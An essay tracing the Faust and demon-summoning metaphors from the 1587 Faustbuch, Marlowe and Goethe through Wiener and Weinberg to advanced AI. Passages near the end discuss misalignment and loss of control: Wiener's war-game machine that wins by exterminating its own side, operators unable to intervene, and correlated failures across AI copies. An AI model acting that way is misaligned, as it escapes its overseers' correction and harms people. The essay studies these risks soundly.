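# Faustian bargains and summoned demons as descriptions of building advanced AI

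## The Faust legend and the summoning of demons

People often invoke two old stories when arguing about advanced artificial intelligence. In one, a scholar gives his soul to the devil in return for knowledge and power. In the other, a magician summons a demon he believes he can command and learns too late that he cannot. Elon Musk drew on the second in October 2014, when he spoke of "summoning the demon", and both have since become common descriptions of what AI companies are doing.

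A Faustian bargain is a knowing exchange of something one should not give up, such as one's soul or safety, for power, knowledge or pleasure. People who describe AI development this way (the pact image) accuse developers of understanding what they are giving up and agreeing to it, while people who compare it to calling up a demon (the summoning image) accuse developers of overestimating their control. The same person could be guilty of both. Better information might stop someone who is overconfident about their control, but it would not stop someone who already understands the exchange and wants it anyway.

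The pact image mostly concerns the choices of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The summoning image concerns misalignment and loss of control. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system.

### The Faustbuch of 1587

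The real Faust was a boastful German who lived from about 1480 to about 1539 and made his living from horoscopes and magic. The earliest record of him is a letter from 1507 in which an abbot, Johannes Trithemius, calls him a fraud who deserves a whipping. Stories gathered around him after his death, and in the autumn of 1587 the Frankfurt printer Johann Spies published the first book of them, now known as the Faustbuch. Its title describes it as a warning to the presumptuous, the inquisitive and the godless. The book sold very well. William Rose (1925), in the introduction to his edition of the English translation, counts at least four reprints and two further editions by the end of that year.

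In that translation, published in London in 1592, Faustus first tries to get what he wants without giving anything in return. He demands that the spirit Mephistopheles obey him until death, bring him whatever he asks for, and answer his questions truthfully. Mephistopheles replies that he can grant nothing without permission from his prince, Lucifer, and that devils give nothing to a man who will not promise to be theirs. Faustus says he will have his request and still not be damned. The spirit tells him that he already belongs to the devils because he has abandoned his faith. By that evening Faustus has given in. He must hand over his body and soul, confirm this in his own blood, become an enemy to all Christians, deny his belief, and let nobody talk him out of the bargain. The last condition is odd because it commits him in advance to refusing any advice to leave.

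The book ends with the devil killing Faustus, and most people who now speak of a Faustian bargain assume a similar ending. In medieval stories, however, pact-makers such as Theophilus, whom the Virgin Mary rescued, usually repented and went free. Shafer (2005), in *The Faust Challenge*, argues that sending such men to hell became the rule only in Reformation Germany, where preachers dwelt on sin and saw Satan everywhere. Spies belonged to a strict branch of Lutheranism and otherwise printed sermons, theology and law. Rose also reads the book as Lutheran, though he reports that one scholar had tried to prove it was a Catholic parody of Luther. Shafer recounts that in the puppet plays of Catholic regions, Faust got a chance to escape on a technicality, because he orders Mephistopheles to make a crucifix and the devil cannot attach the inscription.

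### Marlowe's sale

Christopher Marlowe adapted the plot for the English stage and kept the wording of some of the articles in the pact. He died in 1593, and the play first appeared in print in 1604 as *The Tragicall History of D. Faustus*. A second version followed in 1616. Alexander Dyce later edited that version as *The Tragical History of Doctor Faustus*.

In the 1604 text, Faustus begins by rejecting the university subjects one by one. He thinks logic only teaches him to argue, medicine cannot raise the dead, and law is for drudges. He gives up divinity after reading in his Bible that the reward of sin is death, but he stops halfway through the verse (Romans 6:23), which goes on to offer eternal life as God's gift. He decides that magic will give him power that stretches as far as the human mind.

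Faustus conjures that night in a circle he has drawn. Inside it he has written the name of Jehovah, forwards and backwards, along with the abbreviated names of saints and the signs of stars. He recites a Latin incantation, sprinkles holy water and makes the sign of the cross. A devil appears, so ugly that Faustus sends it away and orders it to come back as a Franciscan friar. It does, and he is delighted. "How pliant is this Mephastophilis!" he says, and credits the force of his spells.

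The next few lines contradict that belief. Faustus orders Mephistopheles to serve him for life, and Mephistopheles replies that he needs Lucifer's permission. Faustus asks whether Lucifer sent him, and he answers, "No, I came now hither of mine own accord." Puzzled, Faustus asks whether the conjuring raised him. Mephistopheles says it was the cause, but only *per accidens*, that is, incidentally. When devils hear someone abuse the name of God and renounce Christ, they come in the hope of getting his soul. The spell alerted Mephistopheles to a soul he might win, but it didn't compel him to come. He showed the obedience that pleased Faustus so much because he wanted something from him.

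Up to this point the play is a summoning story, and Faustus has misjudged his control just as the summoning image describes. It becomes a pact story when he learns of his mistake and carries on. He himself offers his soul for twenty-four years of pleasure and service, and nobody tricks him about what he will lose. Mephistopheles has just told him what it is like to have lost heaven and begged him to drop his questions. Faustus should have found this warning more persuasive because it came from a devil who hoped to win his soul.

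At their next meeting Mephistopheles asks for a deed of gift in blood. Faustus stabs his arm, but the blood congeals before he can finish writing, so Mephistopheles fetches hot coals to make it run again. Faustus finishes and sees the words *Homo fuge* ("Flee, man") on his arm, but hands over the deed anyway. Under its five conditions, he becomes a spirit "in form and substance", and Mephistopheles becomes his servant, brings him whatever he wants, stays invisibly in his house and appears in any shape he likes. In return, Lucifer may carry off Faustus's body and soul after twenty-four years. Faustus then says he thinks hell is a fable. "Ay, think so still, till experience change thy mind," answers Mephistopheles, who has already said that he is in hell even as he speaks.

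Faustus gets much less from the pact than he had planned. He had meant to wall Germany with brass and rule as its king. After the pact he travels, hits the Pope on the ear, cheats a horse-dealer out of forty dollars and fetches grapes in January for a pregnant duchess. His servant, Mephistopheles, also refuses some orders. When Faustus asks for a wife, Mephistopheles brings him a devil in women's clothes, with fireworks. When Faustus asks who made the world, Mephistopheles will not tell him. Faustus protests that Mephistopheles is bound to answer everything, and Mephistopheles replies that this covers only answers that do not harm hell.

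Marlowe's Faustus has several chances to back out. A Good Angel tells him that it is never too late, if he can repent. An Evil Angel replies that devils will tear him to pieces if he does. When he calls on Christ, Lucifer arrives and accuses him of breaking his promise, although the deed Faustus read aloud contains no promise about Christ. Near the end, an old man almost persuades him to repent. Mephistopheles threatens Faustus, who confirms his vow in blood again and then asks Mephistopheles to torture the old man. Even in this version, then, the bargain hurts someone who didn't sign it, although Faustus bears nearly all the harm.

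In the last scene the clock strikes eleven, and Faustus has an hour left before the devils take him at midnight. He begs time to stop and offers to serve a thousand years in hell, or a hundred thousand, if his punishment will then end.

It is hard to tell whether Faustus could have escaped his bargain. The Good Angel and the scholars who visit him think God would still forgive him, but he thinks his offence is past pardon. Fear and his own taste for what the devils provide keep him in the bargain much more than the document does.

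### The circle and the holy water

The summoning image depends on Faustus's equipment. In the English Faust book, he goes at dusk to a crossroads in a wood near Wittenberg and uses a wand to draw a circle in the dust, with more circles and characters inside it. The devil then makes a noise like a thousand wagons and runs around the circle. Lightning strikes at the four corners of the wood, and a dragon hovers overhead. A flame comes down to within three fathoms of Faustus's head and turns into a burning man, who also runs around the circle. Nothing crosses the circle, though at one point Faustus, half stunned, thinks of stepping out and going home.

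The circle in that scene protects the conjurer by enclosing him, and leaves the demon free in the rest of the wood. Marlowe's Faustus also believes that the names and signs inside it force spirits to rise. Like the holy water and the sign of the cross, they let the conjurer borrow the authority of God, which devils must respect, to command them. The weakness of this method is that Faustus relies on an authority he has just renounced. His incantation dismisses the threefold power of Jehovah and, a few words later, commands Mephistopheles to appear in Jehovah's name.

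Yet in both versions Faustus chooses to leave the circle, which never fails. In the Faust book he tells the spirit to come to his house the next day, and in Marlowe he asks Mephistopheles to meet him in his study at midnight. Both pacts then require the devil to be in his house at all times. Faustus took precautions for the first meeting, when he was frightened, but gave them up once the spirit seemed cooperative and he wanted more from it.

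In Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's version, a trap does hold the devil, but only for a few hours. Schuhmann (2025), in *Demand'st thou, Pedant, too, a document?*, reads the play through the history of contract law and gives this episode close attention. Mephistopheles has followed Faust into his study in the shape of a poodle, and a pentagram on the threshold stops him from leaving, because devils must go out the way they came in. Faust is pleased to hear that hell has laws, since a being who obeys laws might also keep a contract, and he takes his lucky capture as evidence that he can do business with his prisoner. Mephistopheles then has spirits sing Faust to sleep and escapes by getting a rat to gnaw through the pentagram.

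An earlier scene of Goethe's *Faust* is a summoning with no bargain in it. Faust uses a book of magic to call the Earth Spirit, a being who embodies the whole activity of nature. It comes in a red flame, and he cannot bear to look at it. When he recovers enough to claim that he is its equal, it tells him that he resembles only the spirit he can comprehend, and vanishes. (Goethe also wrote *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem about a beginner who cannot stop the magic he has started.)

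### Goethe's wager

Goethe's *Faust*, published in two parts in 1808 and 1832, has a different kind of agreement from Marlowe's. The agreement follows from a bet in the prologue, where Mephistopheles wagers with God that he can lead Faust astray. God allows him to try for as long as Faust lives, adding that people go wrong as long as they strive.

The pact scene in *Faust Part I* begins with Mephistopheles making the traditional offer to serve Faust in this world if Faust will serve him in the next. Schuhmann classes this as a contract for the exchange of services. Faust says he cares little about the next world, but he does not accept the offer because he doubts that the devil has anything worth having. He says that gold runs away like quicksilver and honour vanishes like a meteor.

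Faust proposes a bet instead. If Mephistopheles can ever make him content with himself and his life, that day may be Faust's last. Mephistopheles accepts, and Faust states the exact losing condition. If he ever says to a passing moment, "Ah, stay a while! You are so lovely!", Mephistopheles may have him, and his time is over.

Schuhmann defines a bet as an agreement between two parties who assert opposite things, with the stake going to the one who turns out to be right. Mephistopheles asserts that he can satisfy Faust, and Faust denies it. Marlowe's Faustus must give up his soul on a fixed date whatever happens, but Goethe's Faust loses his only if Mephistopheles succeeds. Faust is sure that his own character makes this impossible, so he expects to get the devil's services and keep his soul.

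Scholars still argue over whether Faust and Mephistopheles conclude a bet, an exchange of services, or both, and Schuhmann calls this one of the most controversial questions about the scene. Some evidence supports an exchange, since Mephistopheles starts work as a servant straight away and insists on a signature in blood, as if he were buying something. Schuhmann thinks it is a bet, and that the agreement is complete once Mephistopheles has called out "Done!" ("Top!" in German) and the two have shaken hands.

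Schuhmann reads the quarrel that follows over the paperwork as a dispute about what makes a promise hold. Mephistopheles trusts documents and ritual. Faust calls him a pedant and says he will not break the pact, because he has promised only to keep striving with all his strength, which he means to do anyway. Schuhmann compares this to a self-enforcing contract in economics, which needs no court because neither side gains by breaking it.

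In popular usage, a Faustian bargain usually means selling one's soul, without the wager in Goethe's version. Gardels, in *You Are Equal To The Spirit You Understand*, mentions readers who think Goethe's Faust sells his soul for technological power. That reading is much closer to the plot of Marlowe's play.

### Philemon and Baucis

By the last act of *Faust Part II*, Faust is very old and very rich. The Emperor has granted him a stretch of coast, where he has reclaimed land from the sea with dikes and canals. Baucis, an old woman who has watched the work from the dunes, remembers human blood and cries of pain at night. She and her husband Philemon live in a hut beside a small chapel and some linden trees, on ground that Faust does not own. He has offered them a property on the new land, but Baucis does not trust land won from water and wants to stay.

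Faust wants the lindens so that he can build a lookout among them and survey everything he has made. The chapel bell maddens him. He tells Mephistopheles to push the couple aside and settle them on the property he has chosen for them. Mephistopheles goes at night with three armed men. When nobody answers the door, they break it down, and the old people die of terror. A traveller whom the couple had once saved from shipwreck fights back. Coals scatter in the struggle and set fire to the straw, and all three bodies burn with the hut.

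"I wanted them moved, not dead," Faust says, and he curses the men who did it. Walter Kaufmann similarly writes in his introduction to *Goethe's Faust* that the deaths involve no tragic conflict for Faust, who had given different instructions. On that reading, the episode is close to what AI researchers call misalignment, in which a powerful servant carries out an order by means its master never intended. But Faust had reason to expect something like this when he ordered Mephistopheles to remove the victims by force. Mephistopheles had recently returned with twenty ships from a voyage he began with two, and had told Faust that war, trade and piracy cannot be separated.

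Philemon, Baucis and the traveller knew nothing of the wager and did not stand to gain from it. Their deaths are the legend's clearest case of third-party risk, meaning danger imposed on people who did not agree to it. Earlier victims in Part One include Gretchen, a young woman Faust seduces, and Gretchen's mother.

Faust himself escapes. Care, a grey spirit who slips in through the keyhole, breathes on him and blinds him. He hears shovels and thinks his workmen are digging a ditch, but spirits of the dead are digging his grave. Mephistopheles remarks, out of Faust's hearing, that the sea will eventually take back all the land. Faust imagines millions of free people living behind the dikes, in some danger and always at work. He says he would dare to tell such a moment, "Stay a while! You are so lovely!" He enjoys the thought of it and then dies.

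Faust has spoken the words that would lose him the bet, but only conditionally, about a future he imagines. Mephistopheles believes he has won and brings out his title to Faust's soul, signed in blood. Critics have disagreed ever since about who won, though Schuhmann cites one who sees a growing consensus that the devil lost. No one in the play rules on the question. Angels arrive scattering roses, and while Mephistopheles is distracted by his attraction to them, they carry off Faust's soul, declaring that they can save anyone who keeps striving. They do not rescue Philemon and Baucis. Mephistopheles complains that he has nobody to appeal to. Schuhmann treats Faust's rescue as an act of mercy by the one authority above both parties, and Shafer sees it as a return to the forgiving stories from before 1587.

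### Five questions

A comparison with the Faust legend is not very informative unless it is clear which version the speaker means. Five questions distinguish the versions: who agrees to the bargain, what they gain, who bears the consequences, whether those who agree know the terms, and whether they can withdraw. The same questions apply equally well to a company or a government.

Marlowe and Goethe differ most sharply in who suffers for the bargain. Marlowe's Faustus bears the main harm himself, while Goethe's Faust escapes it. Both versions differ from the bare summoning story, in which a conjurer calls up a demon without striking a bargain, so he has no terms to know, only a mistaken belief about his own power.

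| | Marlowe | Goethe | Bare summoning story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees? | Faustus and Lucifer, with Mephistopheles as go-between | Faust and Mephistopheles, inside an earlier bet between Mephistopheles and God | Nobody; the conjurer gives orders |
| What do they gain? | 24 years of service, which Faustus spends largely on travel and tricks | The devil's services for Faust; a chance at his soul for Mephistopheles | The use of a power greater than the conjurer's own |
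| Who pays? | Faustus, with body and soul; the old man, with bodily torment | Philemon, Baucis, the traveller, Gretchen and her mother; Faust's soul goes free | The conjurer and anyone within the demon's reach |
| Do they know the terms? | Yes, but Faustus does not believe in hell | Faust does; the people who die do not | No; the conjurer mistakes cooperation for obedience |
| Can they withdraw? | By repenting, though devils threaten to tear Faustus apart if he does | The wager has no exit clause; heaven overrides it | Only if the conjurer can send the demon back |

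## Scientists who used these images before modern AI, 1932 to 2000

### Physicists and Faust

Physicists cast themselves in the Faust story before their work posed any great danger. Niels Bohr held a small conference each year at his institute in Copenhagen, and it ended with a comic show. Because 1932 was the centenary of Goethe's death, the younger guests at that April's conference staged a parody of *Faust*. *Faust and the physicists* (Smith, 2008) describes the show. Max Delbrück, later a central figure in molecular biology, wrote most of it. The players wore masks of their senior colleagues. Bohr was God, the famously rude Wolfgang Pauli was Mephistopheles, and Albert Einstein's friend Paul Ehrenfest was Faust.

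Mephistopheles tempts this Faust with Pauli's theory of the neutrino, a proposed particle with neither mass nor charge. The devil wins his bet with God if Faust finds the idea so beautiful that he asks it to stay. But publicity is Faust's downfall. When a press photographer comes on stage, he strikes a pose, speaks the fatal words and dies. An actor playing James Chadwick then walks on with a black ball balanced on one finger and announces the discovery of the neutron, which the real Chadwick had made shortly before the conference.

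Smith finds this ominous. The neutron made possible the chain reaction that Leo Szilard thought of the following year, and many of the physicists at the conference later worked on the atomic bomb. But that significance comes from hindsight, since nobody in the room yet knew how to release the energy of the nucleus. The script is a satire of vanity and strange theories. These physicists knew their Goethe, but the show does not prove that they saw themselves in danger of damnation.

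The comparison became serious after Hiroshima. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, the physicist Freeman Dyson said that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, had made a Faustian bargain with the US Army. In Dyson's account, the Army is the devil and Oppenheimer is Faust, who gains the chance to do physics with more money and people than any university could give him. Lamperti (2012) cites the remark with approval in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* and thinks the biography *American Prometheus* should have been called *American Faust*.

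I. I. Rabi, another physicist of that generation, used to say that people who made this comparison had never read *Faust*. A review in *American Scientist* (2000) of Silvan Schweber's book *In the Shadow of the Bomb* suggests he may have meant that scientists who built the weapon to stop a murderous dictatorship had not sold their souls. The review concedes that the bomb raised physicists' prestige and brought some of them close to power in Washington. Rabi's objection works better for comparisons with Marlowe's play than with Goethe's, where Faust ends with a public-spirited plan and responsibility for three deaths.

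In The Nation's *Mythologizing the Bomb*, the beauty of the physicists' calculations hides from them the terms of their "truly Faustian contract". But Faustus signs after Mephistopheles has spelled out the terms. If the physicists did not know what they were agreeing to, they resemble the conjurer who misjudges a power he has summoned.

### Wiener on sorcery

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. His work helped to create automation, and he warned about it in books, articles and speeches. Doug Hill's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) recounts that Wiener refused to take part in military and corporate projects, which hurt his income and reputation. He knew that less scrupulous engineers could still use his techniques. In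 *Cybernetics* he accepts responsibility for releasing these techniques into "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima".

His last book, published in 1964 after his death, brings in the devil early. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, points out that in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God plays a game for human souls against a devil whom he himself created. An all-powerful God could not lose, so if the contest is real, the creator must have limits and his creature might beat him. Wiener thought inventors were now in this position. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers and improved with experience. (The golem of the title is the clay man that a rabbi of Prague, in the legend, brought to life.)

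Wiener says that two centuries earlier the Inquisition would have punished a scholar who claimed to build machines that learn, whereas a computer company would now be glad to hire him. He asks whether anything in the old charge of sorcery still holds, and looks for the answer in the Black Mass. The sorcerer shares the orthodox belief that a priest turns bread into the body of Christ, and that the consecrated bread can work further miracles. He differs from the believer only in wanting those miracles for himself. The power is good, and the sin lies in how he uses it. Simon Magus, who tries in the Bible to buy miraculous powers from Saint Peter, commits much the same offence.

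Wiener thinks this reasoning holds even without the theology. Automation gives people powers that look almost supernatural to a layman, and someone who uses them for personal profit or to start a nuclear war does the moral equivalent of sorcery. He doesn't object to making automata or studying how they work, which he calls legitimate curiosity. His argument therefore covers more than the usual summoning story, because it doesn't require a demon and even a conjurer with perfect control could be guilty.

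Wiener's modern sorcerer is the "gadget worshiper", a type of engineer or manager who loves power, finds human beings undependable and chooses meek subordinates. He likes machines even better because they are fast, want nothing and never talk back. Wiener suspects that the gadget worshiper also wants to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision, though he admits that this is hard to establish in any particular case.

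People have many ways of avoiding responsibility for terrible decisions. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat, and armies include some blank cartridges among the live ones they issue to a firing squad. Wiener expects the official who starts the last nuclear war to ease his conscience in a similar way. A machine is ideal for this purpose if nobody can fully understand it and everyone takes it to be objective. Unlike Marlowe's Mephistopheles, who tells Faustus what hell is like before he signs, Wiener's mechanical slave will not question its master.

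### Magic that does what it is told

Wiener believed that sorcery also endangers the sorcerer, and he cited stories as evidence. In one from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a jar and frees a jinni that has decided to kill its rescuer. The fisherman flatters it into climbing back inside.

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a magician goes out and leaves his apprentice to fill a water barrel. The boy is lazy, so he uses the part of a spell he remembers to make a broom fetch the water. The broom works quickly and well. When the barrel overflows, the boy realizes he has forgotten the words that stop the broom, and he nearly drowns before the magician returns and says them.

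In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", nobody rescues the couple who acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes. The husband wishes for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. They wish their son back, but when they hear knocking that night, they know he has not come back in the flesh, and they use the third wish to send the ghost away.

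Wiener concludes that magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". This fits the monkey's paw exactly but the other stories less well, since the jinni means to kill the fisherman and the apprentice asks for the right thing but cannot make it stop. Wiener worried about obedient machines that had bad instructions or could not be interrupted, and did not think that machines would hate anyone.

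In Wiener's main example, a war game, programmers give a learning machine a conventional definition of victory, and a government relies on the machine to decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. Wiener knew of nothing to contradict the idea that the United States and Russia were toying with such a scheme. If the definition does not require the programmers' own side to survive, the machine may win by exterminating that side, without malfunctioning or rebelling. This is one way misalignment can arise, and Wiener describes it without assuming that the machine has wishes of its own.

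Wiener doubted that programmers would think of everything, even if a careful one could presumably add the missing condition. He argued that armies always base their war games on earlier wars, and no one had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there were no experts to ask. Many of those making the guesses also had an interest in the answer. If nuclear war was plainly suicidal, generals would lose much of their purpose and missile companies would lose their market, while people who predicted light damage could appear patriotic. He thought many people in this situation would ask for the £200 and forget to specify that the son must live.

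Wiener also argued that people usually get what they want in stages, comparing each result with what they expected and turning back if necessary. He thought catastrophe much more likely if a machine did this internally and nobody could inspect the process until it had finished. He wrote that he would hate to take the first ride in a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could seize before it hit a tree. He had limited faith in failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, because their designers can prepare only for dangers they have already recognised.

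Even the handle may not help. Hill quotes a 1960 article, also by Wiener, in which a driver reacts to what he sees only after the car has run into a wall. Wiener adds that an operator who does not understand what a machine is doing may lack the information to decide whether to intervene. Both points concern what people now call loss of control, and the second applies even to a slow machine with a good off switch.

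Wiener's remedy was to keep a person involved throughout. An expert linguist would choose among a translating machine's alternative sentences instead of approving a finished text, and a doctor would take suggestions from a diagnostic machine but make the diagnosis himself. This works when somebody can recognise a good result. Wiener worried most about nuclear war, where by his own account nobody could do this, so his remedy was weakest there.

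### Weinberg's offer

Alvin Weinberg helped design the first large nuclear reactors during the Second World War and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1955 to 1973. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that atomic power "can cure as well as kill", according to a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He was unusually confident that engineering could solve social problems. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) credits him with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965 and follows his efforts to promote the idea.

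In 1971 the same man told a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society." *Science* published the talk in 1972 as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", and Nuclear Green, a blog that favours nuclear power, reproduces the main passage. He said the engineers offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy in the breeder reactor. In his account, even their ordinary reactors produced energy more cheaply than fossil fuels and, with proper handling, caused almost no pollution. In exchange, the engineers demanded "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to providing.

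Dyson cast the scientist as Faust, but Weinberg gave that part to society. His scientists are like Mephistopheles: they supply a "magical" service and say what must be given in return. It is debatable whether society had agreed to anything. Congress let private utilities own reactors from 1954, and Weinberg noted in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1978) that American voters had later defeated proposals for nuclear moratoriums by two to one. He did not take the votes as consent, and he doubted that a major source of energy could survive if a third of the public feared or rejected it.

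Weinberg thought the trade worth making because of the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. In a breeder, it absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which can. In *Nuclear Energy* (1979), Weinberg estimated that a breeder needs a sixtieth as much uranium as an ordinary reactor, which makes even very poor ores worth mining. He had calculated that with ordinary reactors alone, America's 3.5 million tons of uranium would fuel 600 to 900 large plants for their lifetimes, and the nuclear age might end around 2060. Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography* (2022) quotes him recalling that he became "obsessed" with the idea that humanity's whole future depended on the breeder. He did not see how everyone could live as well as people in rich countries without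 cheap energy that would not run out.

He also had doubts about the alternatives to nuclear power. In 1979 he warned that burning fossil fuels might double the carbon dioxide in the air by about 2050 and warm the Earth by about 2°C. He thought fusion might never work. He wanted to push solar power as hard as possible but thought it too intermittent and expensive to supply all the energy needed. He could not say how much extra people should pay for solar power to avoid the disadvantages of nuclear power, and he admitted that proper safety measures might price nuclear power out of the market.

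### What the vigilance would cost

A large reactor contains about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, which Weinberg compared to the amount that accompanies the decay of all the uranium in the oceans. Operators can stop the chain reaction but not the radioactive decay. A week after shutdown, the fuel may still give off 8,500 kilowatts of heat and will melt if nobody cools it.

He calculated the expected number of accidents a year by multiplying the number of reactors by the probability that any one of them would have a serious release that year. He took this probability to be 1 in 20,000, from a 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. A hundred reactors would then have an accident every 200 years on average, and ten thousand, which he thought the world might eventually need, would have one every two years. Rasmussen thought his figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the probability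 were ten times higher, the larger fleet would have five accidents a year.

The owner of one reactor might reasonably accept a risk of 1 in 20,000, but Weinberg did not believe the industry as a whole could, because "TV converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere". As more reactors were built, each one therefore had to be safer.

In 1978 he described the institutions he had in mind. The United States would confine breeders to about a hundred isolated sites, ten to a site, and guard them as it had guarded its nuclear plants during the war. He said this would sacrifice freedom for order, though only for the perhaps 200,000 people who would operate the plants. Specialised organisations would take over from the small utilities, and a professional elite would run the reactors. He later complained that a plant superintendent earned $40,000 a year while the pilot of a transatlantic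 jumbo jet earned about $100,000.

The institutions would also have to last. Someone must look after a damaged reactor even if the accident bankrupts its owner, and Weinberg wanted governments to take charge of the waste because they outlive companies. He thought it quite possible to keep the waste safe for a thousand years, after which it would be no more hazardous than the original uranium. Society could decline his bargain, but it would have great trouble withdrawing later, because the nuclear system, "once started, can hardly be abandoned".

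He thought that only the breeders required this in full, and that ordinary reactors needed much less of it because their fuel supply limited how many there could be and how long they could be used.

### Critics and defenders of the bargain

Allen Kneese, an economist at the research organisation Resources for the Future, accepted Weinberg's description and used it to attack benefit-cost analysis, the usual way of making such decisions and one he had long practised. In *The Faustian Bargain*, which gave the September 1973 issue of the organisation's magazine its title, he argues that benefit-cost analysis cannot tell society whether to strike the bargain, because the question is ethical, and that the calculation may obscure this.

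In Weinberg's bargain, the people who enjoy the electricity are not the people who guard the sites several centuries later, and the guards have no chance to refuse. Comparing one group's gains with the other's losses doesn't settle whether the first group may commit the second. Weinberg thought that giving up nuclear power would burden later generations more than managing it would. He may have been right, but an earlier generation would still be making that decision for them.

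Amory Lovins and John Price objected in *Non-Nuclear Futures* that societies that use a lot of energy are bound to be coercive. Weinberg's guarded sites gave this objection some support. Weinberg reviewed the book in 1976 and answered that energy also gives people more control over their time. He asked what would happen if Lovins and Price won the argument. Lovins had proposed coal as a bridge to renewable energy, and Weinberg asked whether it was right to ignore the carbon dioxide. Lovins replied that he did worry about it, but that nuclear power would not prevent heavy use of coal.

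Nuclear Green, looking back on this dispute in 2010, calls Lovins's plan a Faustian bargain too. Used this broadly, the phrase loses most of its meaning, since it would fit any energy policy with a grave drawback. Spiewak had already remarked, in the preface to a 1985 collection in Weinberg's honour, that people both used and misused the term.

An article from the International Atomic Energy Agency casts doubt on nuclear imagery in general, arguing that people linked radioactivity with uncanny scientists and universal doom decades before anyone discovered fission. According to the article, these images go back to alchemy and have more to do with worries about authority and social change than with technical facts. This is a good reason to distrust images of mutant monsters, but a weaker objection to Weinberg's image, which he tied to particular quantities and demands.

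Supporters of nuclear power disliked the phrase. Weinberg reported in 1979 that they would have preferred Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humanity, and that scholars had told him Goethe's Faust did not really make a bargain. He said his meaning had been clear anyway. He added that he had often pointed out that Goethe's Faust was redeemed, and he quoted the lines promising salvation to those who keep striving, which he took to mean that people would eventually master this "complex and unforgiving technology".

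By 1979 at the latest, Weinberg was claiming Goethe's ending, in which Faust is rescued. The passage on the bargain in his original talk does not mention that ending and describes a plain exchange, which is closer to Marlowe. Goethe's ending also suits Weinberg less well than he thought, because Faust's engineering does not earn him his rescue.

Weinberg was writing soon after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. As far as he could tell, the Rasmussen study had not foreseen the combination of closed valves and operator errors that caused the accident. But he noted that the operators had contained it, as others had after a candle started a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, and that radiation had harmed nobody in either case. His opponents called this foolish optimism. The two recoveries show that people can cope with a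 surprise, but they are weak evidence that operators could keep improvising successfully at thousands of reactors over several centuries.

### Could better reactors remove the price?

Nuclear Green argues that Weinberg's own laboratory had made the bargain potentially obsolete before he named it. Oak Ridge had developed a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten fluoride salts. These salts do not burn, unlike the liquid sodium that cools many breeders. Operators can remove troublesome gases such as xenon while the reactor is running, and the reactor can destroy plutonium and the other long-lived elements in nuclear waste. Because the fuel would be less dangerous and the waste shorter-lived, they would require less vigilance, and for a shorter time.

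Spiewak records that Oak Ridge built experimental reactors of the general kind proposed, but that the sodium-cooled type won out and work on liquid fuel stopped. Weinberg was sympathetic to the proposal. After Three Mile Island, he asked whether engineers had the nerve, and governments and companies the money, to go back and design a more resistant reactor. But a safer design does not settle who will look after the reactor in a hundred years. *Beyond the Technological Fix* concludes that improved technology can certainly reduce the side effects of nuclear energy, but that permanent institutions will probably also be necessary.

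Weinberg returned to the bargain in 1995. In *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (1996), the Japanese translation of his sequel to the *Science* article, he asks whether each side had kept its part. The engineers' record was mixed. At the start of 1990 the world had 426 reactors and another 96 under construction, together enough to supply about 6% of its primary energy. Most had been economic successes, but no American utility had ordered one since 1976. The breeder also worked, and the French breeder Phénix produced 1.13 new atoms of plutonium for each atom it burned.

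The breeder was too expensive to build. In 1972 Weinberg's colleagues expected it to cost $100 more per kilowatt than an ordinary reactor, a difference that fuel savings would cover if uranium rose to about $75 a kilogram. By 1991 uranium cost only about $15, and the difference in construction costs had probably grown to $500 per kilowatt. For the breeder to break even, uranium would have to cost more than $500 a kilogram. At that price it might be economical to extract uranium from seawater, which would make ordinary reactors an inexhaustible energy source too. Weinberg conceded that the dream of the sodium-cooled breeder had faded, though he hoped that other types, including molten-salt breeders, might prove cheaper.

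The engineers had therefore not delivered the main thing they offered. Society got ordinary reactors instead, and by Weinberg's 1978 reasoning it owed much less vigilance in return.

### From reactors to learning machines

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that *Wired* magazine published in 2000. He uses "Faustian bargain" for nanotechnology, the construction of devices from individual molecules, because it offers great power but risks destroying the living world. He also points out that the three technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials.

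With both Weinberg's reactors and AI, people who build the technology describe it as dangerous, a risk that looks tolerable for one machine adds up across thousands, and people may find it hard to give up something they have come to depend on. But Weinberg's safeguards rely on radioactive fuel staying where its owners put it. Guards and empty land offer some protection against a meltdown, but much less against a program that someone can copy and run elsewhere.

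Weinberg was also unusually specific about the risks and demands of his bargain. Before anyone had built a fleet of breeder reactors, he said what could go wrong, estimated how often, and listed the institutions he thought the fleet would need. This was easier to do for reactors because they have no aims. Their operators have to watch for breakdowns and sabotage, but not for a reactor that carries out its instructions in a way they never intended, as Wiener's war machine does.

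His formula for accidents would also need more care. With *N* copies of an AI system, *N* × *p* still gives the average number of failures. But copies of one program share the same faults, so they might run for years without trouble and then fail in thousands of places on the same day.

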